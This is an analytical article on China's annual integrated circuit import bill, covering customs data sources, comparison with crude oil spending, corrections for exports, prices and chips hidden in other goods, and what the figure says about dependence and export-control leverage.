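# China's annual integrated circuit import bill as a measure of chip dependence

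## What the import figure counts and how large it is

China is the world's largest buyer of foreign integrated circuits, and its customs administration reports every month how much the country paid for them. The annual import bill was about $424 billion in 2025. Analysts and officials use it as a rough measure of how much China depends on foreign chips, and they often compare it with the country's spending on crude oil. Because the United States and several allies restrict sales of advanced chips to China, a large bill can look like a sign that China is highly exposed to those restrictions.

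An integrated circuit (IC), or chip, is an electronic circuit made on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Chips range from server processors to the parts worth a few cents that steady the voltage in phone chargers. The import bill is the total value of all imported chips, as declared at the border. It is a gross figure, so it includes chips that factories in China solder into phones and then export, and it does not subtract the 1.44 trillion yuan of chips that China exported in 2025.

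### Where to find it

The import figure comes from the General Administration of Customs, or China Customs, which publishes a monthly table of major import commodities by quantity and value, in separate yuan and dollar editions. Integrated circuits have their own row among the electronic components. The table gives both monthly and year-to-date totals, so December's year-to-date total is the annual figure.

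The National Bureau of Statistics of China's annual *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* includes the chip import figure. For 2025 it lists imports of 591.7 billion chips, up 7.8% on 2024, worth 3,035.5 billion yuan, up 10.7%. Chips made up 16.4% of China's goods imports by value that year.

The communiqué gives trade values only in yuan, but they can be converted to dollars using total goods imports. It puts these at 18,479.5 billion yuan in 2025. An OECD series in *International Merchandise Trade Statistics* (2026), hosted on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, puts them at $2,584.8 billion. *China posts strong growth in goods exports and flat import performance* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites China Customs for the same figure, rounded to $2.58 trillion. Dividing the yuan total by the dollar total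 gives a rate of 7.15 yuan to the dollar, which makes the chip bill a little over $424 billion.

UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, is better for long series and for comparing countries. It sorts goods by the Harmonized System (HS), an international classification in which heading 8542 covers electronic integrated circuits. The query for the annual figures uses China as reporter, World as partner, imports as the flow and 8542 as the commodity code. Values are in dollars. Hong Kong and Macao report separately, so "China" means the mainland.

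The chip exports to China that other countries report differ from China's import figure. A seller may record Hong Kong as the destination of chips that end up in Shenzhen, and import values normally include freight and insurance, which export values leave out.

### What HS 8542 includes

Heading 8542 has separate lines for processors and controllers, memories, amplifiers, other integrated circuits, and parts. It includes chips that have not yet been packaged, whether they are unmounted dies (bare pieces of silicon) or still part of an uncut processed wafer. Blank silicon wafers prepared for chipmaking go under heading 3818. A chip that arrives already mounted in a server or on a graphics board normally enters the statistics as computer equipment, outside 8542.

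"Semiconductors" is a wider term than "integrated circuits", and much of the conflict between published figures comes from treating the two as synonyms. Diodes, single transistors, light-emitting diodes and solar cells are all semiconductor devices, but they fall under heading 8541, separate from integrated circuits. An industry total for semiconductors usually includes most of these devices, as well as sensors.

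The customs data contain other traps of this kind. The data vendor CEIC carries the Chinese customs lines side by side, and three of them for 2025 are easy to confuse:

| Customs line, 2025 | Billion yuan | About, in $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic integrated circuits | 3,035.5 | 424 |
| High-tech products: electronics | 3,370.2 | 471 |
| Semiconductor manufacturing equipment | 319.3 | 45 |

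The high-tech electronics figure is 11% larger than the chip import figure. Chipmaking equipment is a separate purchase that means something different for dependence. Adding it to the chip bill gives about $469 billion, which is, by coincidence, nearly the same as the high-tech electronics figure. Finding "about $470 billion" in two places therefore does not confirm it as the chip bill, because one source may have added equipment and the other may have used the high-tech electronics figure.

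### The series since 2013

The table below compares China's import bills for chips and crude oil. The 2025 row comes from the communiqué, and the 2024 row is calculated from its growth rates, with dollar values converted as above. The rows for 2013 to 2023 follow China Customs' annual totals but are approximate. They show the trend well enough, but a single year's figure is worth checking in Comtrade (where crude oil is heading 2709) before quoting it.

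| Year | Chips, $ billion | Chips, trillion yuan | Chips, billion units | Crude oil, $ billion | Chip bill ÷ crude bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 231 | 1.4 | 266 | 220 | 1.05 |
| 2014 | 218 | 1.3 | 286 | 228 | 0.96 |
| 2015 | 230 | 1.4 | 314 | 134 | 1.72 |
| 2016 | 227 | 1.5 | 342 | 117 | 1.94 |
| 2017 | 260 | 1.8 | 377 | 162 | 1.60 |
| 2018 | 312 | 2.1 | 418 | 240 | 1.30 |
| 2019 | 306 | 2.1 | 445 | 241 | 1.27 |
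| 2020 | 350 | 2.4 | 543 | 176 | 1.99 |
| 2021 | 433 | 2.8 | 635 | 257 | 1.68 |
| 2022 | 416 | 2.8 | 538 | 366 | 1.14 |
| 2023 | 349 | 2.5 | 480 | 337 | 1.04 |
| 2024 | 385 | 2.74 | 549 | 325 | 1.19 |
| 2025 | 424 | 3.04 | 592 | 297 | 1.43 |

China's annual integrated circuit import bill was between $350 billion and $400 billion in 2020, 2023 and 2024. Many articles still give that range, but it is too low for 2025 and far too low for 2026.

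China's integrated circuit import bill in 2025 was the highest on record in yuan, by a clear margin. In dollars it was lower than in 2021, when a dollar bought only about 6.45 yuan. China also imported fewer chips in 2025 than in 2021.

### 2026 so far, in yuan and in dollars

Growth has been much faster in 2026. Chip imports rose 56.6% in the first three quarters, according to a customs vice-minister quoted by the financial outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *海关总署：前三季度我国进口存储部件增长1.5倍* (2026). For January through October, the increase was 58%, the People's Daily website (人民网) reported in *10月进口增速再超出口，中国市场在买啥？* (2026). This implies a rise of about 70% in October alone. Higher prices account for much of the growth.

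Both percentages measure growth in yuan, so converting them to import values requires an assumption. The growth rates imply that about 82% of China's total goods imports in 2025 came in the first ten months. If chip imports were spread over the year in the same way, China bought about 2.5 trillion yuan of chips in January to October 2025 and about 3.95 trillion in the same months of 2026, already well above the total for all of 2025.

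The dollar figure depends on the exchange rate, which has changed. Yicai Global's *Tech Boom Helps China’s Trade Jump 38% in October* (2026) puts China's total goods imports for the ten months at $2.74 trillion, up 29%, or 18.82 trillion yuan, up 23.6%. Growth was higher in dollars because the yuan rose, to an average of about 6.87 per dollar over the ten months, so each yuan spent converts into more dollars than it did a year earlier. The gap was wider in October alone, with growth of 42% in dollars and 34.7% in yuan.

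The conversion is a single multiplication:

growth factor in dollars = growth factor in yuan × (last year's yuan per dollar ÷ this year's yuan per dollar)

For total imports, the last term is 1.29 ÷ 1.236, or about 1.044. Applying the same factor to chips turns a 58% rise in yuan into a rise of roughly 65% in dollars. Either figure can be correct in a headline, but applying the 58% yuan growth rate to the 2025 dollar total of $424 billion gives $670 billion, which leaves out the currency effect.

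A 58% rise on 3.04 trillion yuan gives a full-year total of 4.8 trillion yuan, or very roughly $700 billion at 6.87 yuan to the dollar. Yicai Global expects trade growth to slow in the last two months because the same months a year earlier were stronger. The full-year total would be near $680 billion if chip imports grew by only 30% in November and December, and near $710 billion if they kept up October's apparent pace. These are all extrapolations, and the dollar edition of the December customs table will replace them in January 2027.

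### Do chips cost China more than oil?

China spent more on imported chips than on imported crude oil in 2025. According to the communiqué, it imported 577.7 million tons of crude for 2,121.7 billion yuan, so the chip bill was 1.43 times the crude bill. Chips also cost slightly more than crude oil, refined petroleum products, natural gas and coal combined, which came to 2,958 billion yuan. In 2024 those four fuels cost more than chips, at about 3,357 billion yuan against 2,742 billion.

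China has spent more on imported chips than on imported crude oil every year since 2015, though in 2023 the margin was only about 4%. Chips were also ahead in 2009, at roughly $120 billion against $89 billion, and in 2010, at roughly $157 billion against $135 billion. Oil at over $100 a barrel then put crude ahead in 2011 and 2012. Chips led again in 2013, but crude was back in front in 2014, as the table shows. The common account, in which chips overtook crude in 2013 and stayed ahead, omits both the earlier lead and the 2014 reversal.

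Most of that fluctuation comes from the oil price. Between 2014 and 2015 the chip bill grew by about 6%, but the ratio jumped from 0.96 to 1.72 because the oil price collapsed. From 2020 to 2022 the chip bill grew by nearly a fifth, but the ratio fell from 1.99 to 1.14 as the crude bill doubled. Anyone using the ratio to measure chip dependence would have concluded that dependence had shrunk by almost half in those two years.

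Lower oil prices also exaggerated the ratio's rise in 2025, though by less. China imported 4.4% more crude than in 2024 but paid 8.3% less for it, so the price per ton fell by about 12%. If oil had stayed at its 2024 price, the ratio would have been 1.26 instead of 1.43.

China imported 400 million tons of crude from January to October 2026, down 15.1%, according to the National Business Daily report *同比大涨35.2%！10月出口继续高位运行，集成电路、自动数据处理设备等产品出口金额翻倍* (张, 2026). With oil prices and chip imports unchanged, that drop would raise the ratio of the chip bill to the crude bill from 1.43 to about 1.68. But conflict in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices, according to Yicai Global, and higher oil prices lower the ratio.

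Tonnage alone doesn't show how much China spent on crude, but it limits the plausible range. With chip spending up 58% and crude tonnage down 15.1%, the yuan price of crude would have had to rise by about 86% to hold the ratio of chip to crude spending at 1.43. For spending on crude to match spending on chips, the price would have had to reach about 2.7 times its 2025 average, or around $190 a barrel, for ten months. No year on record comes close to that. Chips almost certainly still cost China more than crude in 2026, and the gap has probably grown.

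September's figures allow a rough comparison of chips with crude. A piece by 董 on the news site Wallstreetcn, *中国9月芯片进出口额高增，原油进口量同比降21.5%、大豆降7.7%，稀土出口同比增6.7%*, lists that month's largest import movements. Chips rose most by value, up 66%. Crude had one of the steepest falls by quantity, down 21.5%, but it is not among the largest rises by value (chips, coal and copper, the last up 31%) or the largest falls (soybeans, down 2%, iron ore and refined products). If that list is a full ranking, the crude bill changed by somewhere between -2% and +31%. Anywhere in that range, chips pulled further ahead of crude that month. October may have been different, as Yicai Global cites the investment bank China International Capital Corporation as finding that energy was the main contributor to that month's increase in imports.

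## Correcting the figure for exports, prices and missing chips

### Subtracting chip exports

China's crude oil import bill is again larger than its chip import bill once chip exports are subtracted. China imported 3,035 billion yuan of chips in 2025 and exported 1,444 billion. Its net chip imports were therefore 1,591 billion yuan (about $223 billion), or 75% of what it paid for crude. China exports very little crude, so the oil figure needs no similar correction.

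China's net chip imports exceeded its crude oil import bill in 2020 and 2021, when it exported roughly $117 billion and $154 billion of chips. The crude bill has been larger since 2022.

The Chinese text of the statistical communiqué, 国家统计局's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), reports that chip exports rose 27.4% in 2025 and imports rose 10.7%. Working back from those rates gives net imports of about 1,609 billion yuan in 2024, so net imports fell by 1% in 2025, even though the gross bill set a record in yuan.

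The gap has widened in 2026. Chip exports rose 101.9% in yuan from January to October, according to Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace on stellar imports* (2026), while imports rose 58%. Applying both rates to the 2025 totals gives a rough growth factor for net imports:

(3,035 × 1.58 − 1,444 × 2.019) ÷ 1,591 = 1.18

Net imports are thus up by about 18%, less than a third of the rate for gross imports. This assumes that imports and exports were spread over 2025 in the same way.

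The subtraction wrongly treats all chips as interchangeable. The table's figures come from *中国芯片产品贸易月度监测报告* (2026), a monthly report on China's chip trade by the Digital Economy Laboratory at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing.

| January to March 2026 | Imports, $ billion | Change on year | Exports, $ billion | Change on year | Net imports, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
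| Memory | 55.7 | +173% | 46.0 | +174% | 9.7 |
| Processors and controllers | 46.7 | +4% | 16.1 | +5% | 30.6 |
| Other integrated circuits | 23.1 | +14% | 9.3 | +18% | 13.7 |
| Amplifiers | 2.6 | +2% | 1.1 | +25% | 1.5 |
| Parts | 0.2 | +22% | 0.1 | +9% | 0.1 |
| All of HS 8542 | 128.2 | +45% | 72.6 | +77% | 55.6 |

Memory was the largest import, but China exported nearly as much of it, so processors made up 55% of the net figure. Exporting more memory doesn't replace a processor that China can't buy elsewhere.

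Ownership is harder to correct for. Caixin's *Chips Drive China's Electronics Exports* (2026) names Samsung, Micron, Intel and AMD among the multinationals that make components in China, some for further processing abroad and some for local assembly into exported products. Provincial data give a rough idea of how exports divide between foreign and Chinese firms. Shaanxi, where Samsung makes flash memory and Micron packages chips, exported $10.9 billion of chips in the first quarter of 2026, up 173%. Hubei and Anhui, the home provinces of the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT, together exported $4.7 billion. The split is only rough because every province has other exporters, and Jiangsu, which exports the most, has big foreign and Chinese plants.

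The trade figures count Samsung's factory in Xi'an as Chinese production, but a Korean company decides what it makes and who gets it. Someone estimating how many chips China could keep for itself might reasonably not subtract such exports from imports. If foreign-owned plants account for more than about 37% of chip exports, leaving their exports out of the subtraction puts net chip imports back above the 2025 crude oil import bill. China Customs' headline releases don't show whether their share is that high, because they report foreign-invested firms' trade only for all goods together. Those firms handled 29% of China's total trade in the first ten months of 2026, based on figures from 新华网's *前10个月我国外贸数据出炉 这些亮点不容错过* (2026), and their share of chip exports is probably higher.

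Leaving those exports out overstates Chinese demand unless the foreign-owned plants' chip imports are left out too. Suppose a plant imports an unpackaged die worth $8, packages it and exports the finished chip for $10. The gross import bill rises by $8 and net imports fall by $2. If the analyst leaves out only the export, the $8 counts as Chinese demand even though the chip has left the country.

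Trade through Hong Kong is a smaller problem for the net figure. Hong Kong took 44% of China's chip exports in the first quarter, and some of those chips may return to mainland buyers. A chip that returns is counted once as an export and once as an import, so subtracting exports from imports cancels it out, except for the trader's margin.

### Chips that leave inside other products

Net imports still include chips that leave China inside other products. Much of this happens under processing trade, in which a factory imports parts, assembles or finishes them, and exports the result. The factory pays no import duty on the parts as long as the product leaves the country. Either the foreign customer supplies the parts and pays the factory a fee, or the factory buys the parts itself.

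Bonded zones, where companies can store or work on foreign goods before paying duty, serve a similar purpose. Yu and Tian (2012), in *China’s Firm-Level Processing Trade*, used transaction records from 2010 and argued that free-trade zones had been important in expanding processing trade. But a chip in a bonded warehouse may go to a laptop exporter or to a carmaker selling in China, so the share of chips entering through these zones isn't the same as the share later exported.

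For all goods, processing trade made up 17.6% of China's imports in 2025. Another 22.5% came in under neither processing nor ordinary trade, including goods entering bonded warehouses. The communiqué doesn't break chips down this way, but China Customs' online query tool can sort a commodity by trade regime and so provide the figure for heading 8542. The processing share for chips is likely to be well above 17.6%, because so much of China's processing trade is electronics. Subtracting processing imports from net imports would be a mistake, because the packaging plant's $8 die is itself a processing import and would be subtracted twice.

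Production figures offer another way to correct for exports. China made 1,541 million mobile phones in 2025 and exported 751 million, or 49%. The export share for cars was 24%. The value of these exports can't simply be subtracted from the chip import bill, because a phone's price also covers its screen, battery, assembly and brand.

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, gives a broader estimate. China accounted for about 35% of world chip demand in 2019 measured by where devices were assembled, and about 24% measured by where their final users were. This suggests that roughly two thirds of the chips going into devices in China served users there. Applying that ratio reduces 2025 net imports from 1.59 trillion yuan to about 1.1 trillion, around half the crude oil import bill.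 If the ratio for phones applied to all devices, the figure would be about 0.8 trillion.

I would not lean hard on either number.

The ratio dates from 2019, leaves out devices that China imports, and is based on the assumption that foreign chips are as common in products sold in China as in exported ones.

*2026年上半年度TMT之科技行业研究*, a study from the credit-rating firm Dagong (崔 and 张, 2026), cites world chip sales of $791.7 billion for 2025. China's gross import bill equals 54% of that total, far more than any plausible estimate of what users in China consume. Part of the reason is that a chip can cross China's border more than once.

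Gao Shiwang, spokesman for the China Chamber of Commerce for Import and Export of Machinery and Electronic Products, told Zhang that the 2026 growth in chip imports essentially mirrors the export boom and is not a full signal of domestic demand. The first-quarter figures mostly fit this view. Chip imports rose by about $40 billion on the year and chip exports by about $32 billion, not counting chips inside exported servers. This support is weaker than it looks, because a worldwide price rise would raise the value of both imports and exports even if the chips were unrelated. Xu Yingming, a researcher at the commerce ministry's institute, told People's Daily Online that the growth came mainly from the expansion of AI computing and partly from a recovery in processing orders.

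Even if Gao is right, re-exported chips can still matter to dependence, because assembly is a large business. China exported $758.3 billion of electronics in 2025, according to Caixin, of which chips were only $201.9 billion. Without foreign chips, a factory in Zhengzhou that builds phones for Europe stops just as quickly as one that builds them for Beijing. An analyst at China Galaxy Securities, quoted by Xinhua, expects China to keep benefiting from the AI boom as a global hub of electronics supply chains. That position depends on a steady supply of components from abroad. The gross bill is therefore a fair starting point for assessing what Chinese industry needs in order to run, but a poor guide to what China's own consumers, companies and data centres use.

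### Separating price from quantity

A bill can rise because China buys more chips or because each chip costs more. In March 2026 the value of chip imports rose 54% and the volume 14%, according to Pantheon Macroeconomics estimates reported by investingLive (2026). Unit value (import value divided by volume), a rough stand-in for average price, therefore rose 35%, since 1.54 ÷ 1.14 = 1.35. At the previous year's unit value, the March bill would have been about $37 billion instead of $50 billion.

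| Period and flow | Value | Quantity | Unit value or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, imports (yuan) | +10.7% | +7.8% | +2.7% |
| 2025, exports (yuan) | +27.4% | +17.4% | +8.5% |
| January–February 2026, exports (dollars) | +72.6% | +13% | +52% |
| March 2026, imports (dollars) | +54% | +14% | +35% |
| October 2026, exports (dollars) | +137% | −2% | +143% |

The January–February row comes from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). For October, 每日经济新闻's *中国10月集成电路出口395.94亿美元 同比增长137.1%* (2026) gives exports of $39.6 billion, up 137.1% from a year earlier. Wen Bin, chief economist at China Minsheng Bank, told 张 that one institution put the rise in export prices at 143%, which implies that the volume fell slightly (2.37 ÷ 2.43 = 0.98). Wen also sees signs that high prices are holding back purchases. The price figure is a single estimate, and if it is even slightly too high, the volume may have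 risen instead.

Memory chips account for most of this. AI servers need a lot of memory, and the few companies that dominate the market have shifted production towards the kinds that data centres buy. That leaves less for phones and personal computers, and new memory factories take years to build. 崔 and 张 date the rise in chip prices to the second half of 2025 and find that higher memory prices are reducing profits and shipments in consumer electronics.

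Memory accounted for about 89% of the rise in China's chip imports in March 2026. The value of memory imports nearly tripled, while processor imports grew by 2.6%. Without memory, the bill would have risen by about 8%, close to the 2025 pace. Memory is prone to such swings. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *2024 Trends in Global Semiconductor Trade* (2025) found that the value of memory shipments rose 79% in 2024.

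The same figures count against a popular explanation of China's export boom. Ma (2026), in *China's semiconductor exports surge 103.9% in Jan-Aug*, quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who credits the AI boom and tight memory supply but gives more weight to the development of China's own chip industry. Early in the year, however, export volume rose 13% while prices rose 52%, and by October volume may not have risen at all.

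Unit value differs from a true price because it also changes with the mix of chips. If a country imports nine chips at 1 yuan each and one at 40 yuan, the average is 4.9 yuan. If it buys eight of the cheap chips and two of the expensive ones the next year, the average rises about 80%, to 8.8 yuan, though neither price has changed. The chips China imports vary in price at least this much. They cost about 5 yuan on average in 2025, but that average includes both server processors and power chips worth a few cents.

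The mix of chips China imports has shifted. In January to July 2025, memory made up 24.9% of chip imports by value and processors 49.6%, according to 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室's *中国芯片产品贸易月度监测报告* (2025). By March 2026 the shares were 46.8% and 34.1%. Higher memory prices can produce that shift even if the number of each type of chip stays the same, so the shares alone aren't enough to determine how much of the 35% is due to price. Calculating unit values separately for memory, processors and the other lines within 8542 helps, but it still misses changes within a line, such as a move to memory chips with twice the capacity.

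Chip counts alone are even less informative. Silverado found that China exported almost three times as many semiconductors as Taiwan in 2024, but still ranks Taiwan as the leading exporter.

### Adding what heading 8542 misses

Counting chips imported inside other equipment raises the bill, whereas the earlier corrections mostly shrink it or its growth. Some of the most important chips, such as AI processors already mounted in servers, enter the statistics as computer equipment. Imports of computers and their parts rose 126.2% in January to October 2026, according to 人民网, more than twice the growth rate of chip imports.

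Adding that whole category to the chip bill would overcorrect, because only the value of the chips inside is relevant. Chips make up most of the price of an AI server but much less of an ordinary desktop's. Many of the parts also leave China again in its exports of computers and related equipment, which totaled $203.1 billion in 2025. A net chip figure that adds computer imports should therefore also subtract computer exports. The 126% is growth in value, so the memory shortage has inflated it too.

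Smuggled AI chips add little to China's spending on foreign chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At an assumed $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost about $4 billion, or 1% of that year's import bill. They would matter far more to China's supply of advanced computing than that percentage suggests.

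Some of the smuggled goods may still appear in Chinese statistics. Smuggling here means breaking American export law, and a buyer may still declare the goods normally when they arrive in China. A server diverted through Southeast Asia could be recorded in the customs data as an ordinary computer import. It would then be indistinguishable from legal trade, and it would be missing from the data entirely only if someone hid or misdeclared it at the Chinese border.

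Computing rented abroad isn't counted in goods trade. When a Chinese company trains an AI model on processors in a Malaysian data centre, the chips stay in Malaysia and the company buys a service. It still depends on foreign chips as much as a company that imports them, so export controls that push firms from buying chips to renting computing can lower the import bill without making China less dependent. China imported 4,456 billion yuan of services in 2025, but the communiqué doesn't show how much of that was computing.

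The corrected total should exclude chipmaking equipment, which has its own customs codes, mainly under heading 8486. The tariff look-up site HTSHub lists lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon, under that heading. Imports of 13 main types of semiconductor equipment rose 50.6% in the first nine months of 2026, 人民网 reports, and those of wire bonders, which connect a chip to its package, rose 106.7%. Losing access to foreign chips would hit China's electronics factories quickly, because chips go into products within months. A machine can make chips for many years, so losing access to foreign equipment would mainly limit how many chips China could make later and how advanced they could be.

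## Judging dependence and leverage from the figure

### How analysts argue from the bill

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published several studies linking China's chip imports to its exposure to American pressure. In *China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence* (2019), James Lewis based his argument not on the import bill but on his figure that factories in China made only 16% of the semiconductors the country used, with Chinese firms making half of that. He expected China to keep importing chips for many years. He also warned that the dependence was mutual, because many American chip companies have plants in China or rely on Chinese firms for work such as testing.

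His CSIS colleague Gregory Allen did use the bill, in *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* (2023). He wrote that China imported more than $350 billion of semiconductors in 2020, more than it spent on oil, and that losing all foreign chips and chip technology would be "economically apocalyptic". That conclusion is about a total embargo, which Allen thought likely if China invaded Taiwan. The controls Washington has imposed are narrower, covering advanced chips and the means of making them. Allen then used the same figure to argue that chip companies also depend on China as a customer, because they need the money.

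At a conference in Nanjing in August 2020, Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said China would again spend at least $300 billion on foreign chips that year (Barrett, 2020). Wei also called decoupling from the United States impossible for now and a threat to the global economy (The Star, 2020). Like Allen the second time, he treated a large bill as evidence of mutual dependence.

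### From a large bill to leverage

Leverage is the harm a supplier country could do to China by withholding chips, given the substitutes China has. The import bill measures what the chips cost, which can be far from what China would lose without them. Suppose a carmaker needs one $2 chip for every $20,000 car. A million of those chips add $2 million to the bill, but if nobody else makes the part, losing them would hold up production of $20 billion worth of cars. If another supplier can deliver an equivalent next month, the harm is close to zero, even though the bill is the same.

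Customs origin is a poor guide to who could withhold the chips. Taiwan has supplied roughly a third of China's chip imports by value in recent years, South Korea about a fifth and the United States only a few percent. Replacing "World" with a single country in the Comtrade query gives that country's exact figure for any year.

The American share is also tiny in export data. According to Panjiva's *Semis Only Small Segment of a Solution to U.S.-China Tensions*, US semiconductor exports to China were $3.33 billion in the year to November 2018, about 1% of China's $311.4 billion bill. Yet in April 2018 the United States barred ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American-designed chips. Production stopped, and within months the company went from healthy profits to near bankruptcy, Allen writes. ZTE had no alternative because international telecoms standards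 specified many of the American parts. President Trump rescued the company at Xi Jinping's request.

The United States has more power over China's chip supply than its 1% share of imports suggests, for two reasons. American companies design many chips that factories in other countries make, and China's statistics usually record an American processor made in Taiwan as Taiwanese. The US government also claims authority, under the foreign direct product rule, over chips that foreign companies make with American software or tools.

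A breakdown by company nationality and product is more useful. The shares of world value added below are Semiconductor Industry Association estimates for 2024, which Kennedy (2026) reproduces in *The Power of Innovation*, another CSIS report. The last row includes some devices outside HS 8542.

| Product group | US | South Korea | Taiwan | Japan | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, including processors | 73% | 2% | 8% | 3% | 7% | 6% |
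| Memory | 22% | 63% | 2% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| Discrete, analog and other | 38% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 19% | 14% |

A voltage regulator belongs in the last row. It costs a few cents, and several countries' firms sell close equivalents. Factories make such parts with older processes, called legacy nodes, whose features measure 28 nanometres or more. China had 30% of the world's legacy capacity in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking, Accessible Data*. If one country stopped selling regulators to China, buyers there would face some redesign and testing, then carry on. (Cheap chips aren't always so easy to replace. In 2021 carmakers halted assembly lines for want of controllers costing a few dollars.)

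An AI processor is much harder to replace. Kennedy says Nvidia holds over 90% of the world market for graphics processors, the main type used for AI. These processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed them data quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Customs counts this memory together with ordinary memory, or misses it when it arrives inside a finished AI server.

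Huawei and other Chinese companies design AI processors, but they compete for scarce production capacity at home. Kennedy reports that 20 to 40% of the chips on a wafer work at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. At a 30% yield, SMIC has to process three wafers of the same layout to get as many usable chips as TSMC gets from one. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, 2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Chinese chips would then be replacing foreign ones, but in a market that export controls have kept small.

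The seller's losses limit leverage too. China's import bill is other countries' revenue, so it measures the sellers' exposure more directly than China's. The think tank ITIF argues in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) that export controls cut American chipmakers' revenue, research and employment, and recommends keeping them to a minimum. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that lost market share could eventually undermine American competitiveness. How much a seller loses depends on whether it has other customers. Memory has been so scarce in 2026 that a supplier could redirect much of what it withheld from China, while a maker of ordinary analog chips in a slack year would lose the sale. High prices can therefore raise the import bill and also reduce what the seller loses by withholding chips.

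Using leverage may also weaken it. Shivakumar and colleagues argue that the controls have done more to speed up China's replacement of foreign technology than to stop its progress. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* replies that replacing imports was already official policy in 2015, three years before the ZTE ban. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* adds that Beijing now expects it could lose access at any time, so strict controls would hardly increase its efforts to replace imports.

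The timing supports Shivakumar and colleagues on one point. Although state funding began in 2014, Chinese suppliers still held only 10 to 15% of the home market for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened. Their share then rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Chinese chipmakers seem to have become willing to buy domestic machines because they worried about losing their foreign suppliers. Most of the gains are probably in equipment for older chips, though, so they have done less to reduce American leverage over AI processors.

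### Why the bill rose, fell and rose again

A fall in the import bill has at least four possible causes, and they mean different things for dependence.

| Cause of a fall | Other signs to look for | What it means for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Controls are biting | Falls concentrated in restricted products and their suppliers | China still needs the chips but can't get them |
| Domestic chips replace imports | Domestic output rises while chip use holds up | Dependence is shrinking |
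| Prices fall | Import volume holds steady | Little change |
| Demand weakens | Import volume and domestic output fall together | Little change, and imports return with demand |

A rising bill is also hard to interpret. The bill grew by 41% between 2019 and 2021, from $306 billion to $433 billion, while the number of chips grew by 43%, so higher prices explain almost none of the increase. Part of it came from the pandemic boom in electronics and part from stockpiling. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei built up inventory from around 2018 in case it lost access to American technology. Chip executives told CSIS that they privately classed some Chinese orders as "non-market demand", meaning orders for far more than the buyers currently needed. A stockpiled chip adds as much to the bill as one used immediately, but it makes China less vulnerable while the stock lasts. Nobody has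 published a reliable figure for the size of the stockpiles.

The bill then fell to $349 billion in 2023. Import volume had already dropped by 15% in 2022, and China's own chip output fell by 9.8% that year. The United States imposed its broad controls on 7 October 2022, so they were in force for less than a quarter of the year, although Shivakumar and colleagues present the fall in output as following them. A simultaneous fall in imports and output fits weak demand much better than controls or the replacement of imports by domestic chips. Companies using up their stockpiles would also have bought less. In 2023 import volume fell by another 11%, and the average value of a chip by about 6%.

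Caines, Jeon and Quijano (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, examined the same episode in *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking*. They compared China's monthly chip imports up to February 2024 with the pre-pandemic trend extended forward. They also compared Taiwan's chip exports to China with its exports to the rest of the world, indexing both to October 2022. They concluded that the fall after the sanctions was probably partly cyclical, that total imports were roughly in line with the pre-pandemic trend, and that access to legacy chips was largely unaffected.

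The study's data support the cyclical explanation. The three-month average of China's imports peaked at $39.9 billion a month in February 2022, fell to $33.5 billion by October, and reached a low of $28.1 billion in January 2023. So more than half of the decline came before the controls could have had much effect. By February 2024 imports were 2% below trend.

Taiwan's exports are better evidence that the controls had some effect. By February 2024, its chip exports to China were 14% below their October 2022 level, while those to the rest of the world were down 5%. If exports to China had also fallen by only 5%, they would have been about 10% higher. Taiwan supplies a third of China's chip imports by value, so the shortfall equals about 3.5% of the import bill, or $12 billion a year at the 2023 level. This rough estimate attributes the whole gap to the controls, but weaker Chinese demand for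 phones and computers could account for some of it.

The study can't show how badly the controls hurt China's access to advanced chips. Customs data don't record the process used to make a chip, and the total import bill can stay on trend even if China gets none of the AI processors it wants. The trend line is also a lenient benchmark for recovery, because the boom of 2020 and 2021 had lifted imports far above it.

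Extending that line gives about $381 billion for 2024 and $397 billion for 2025. The actual bills were $385 billion and $424 billion, so imports recovered to the trend and then exceeded it by 7%. Volume rose by 14% in 2024 and nearly 8% in 2025. Apricitas' *America & China's Chip Race*, written during the recovery, argued that rising domestic output and sanctions had together "put a lid on" chip imports. Net imports fit that claim better than the gross bill, which soon reached a record in yuan. In 2025, net imports fell by about 4% in number of chips and 1% in yuan. Chinese production was probably covering some of the growth in demand that year, while re-exports drove up the gross bill.

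### Self-sufficiency targets and results

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan launched in 2015, aimed to raise China's self-sufficiency rate for chips to 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. According to Allen, the central government's main chip fund raised $21 billion in 2014 and $35 billion in 2019. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* lists a further $47.5 billion in May 2024. Kennedy cites an estimate of $142 billion for all Chinese government support from 2014 to 2023, a third of one year's import bill.

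Chips made in China met about 30% of domestic consumption in 2025, according to Shivakumar and colleagues, which is far short of the 70% target. Lewis put the share at 16% in 2019, so it has nearly doubled, rising by a little over two percentage points a year. At that pace China would reach 70% in about 2042, though the two estimates may use different methods and progress has probably sped up.

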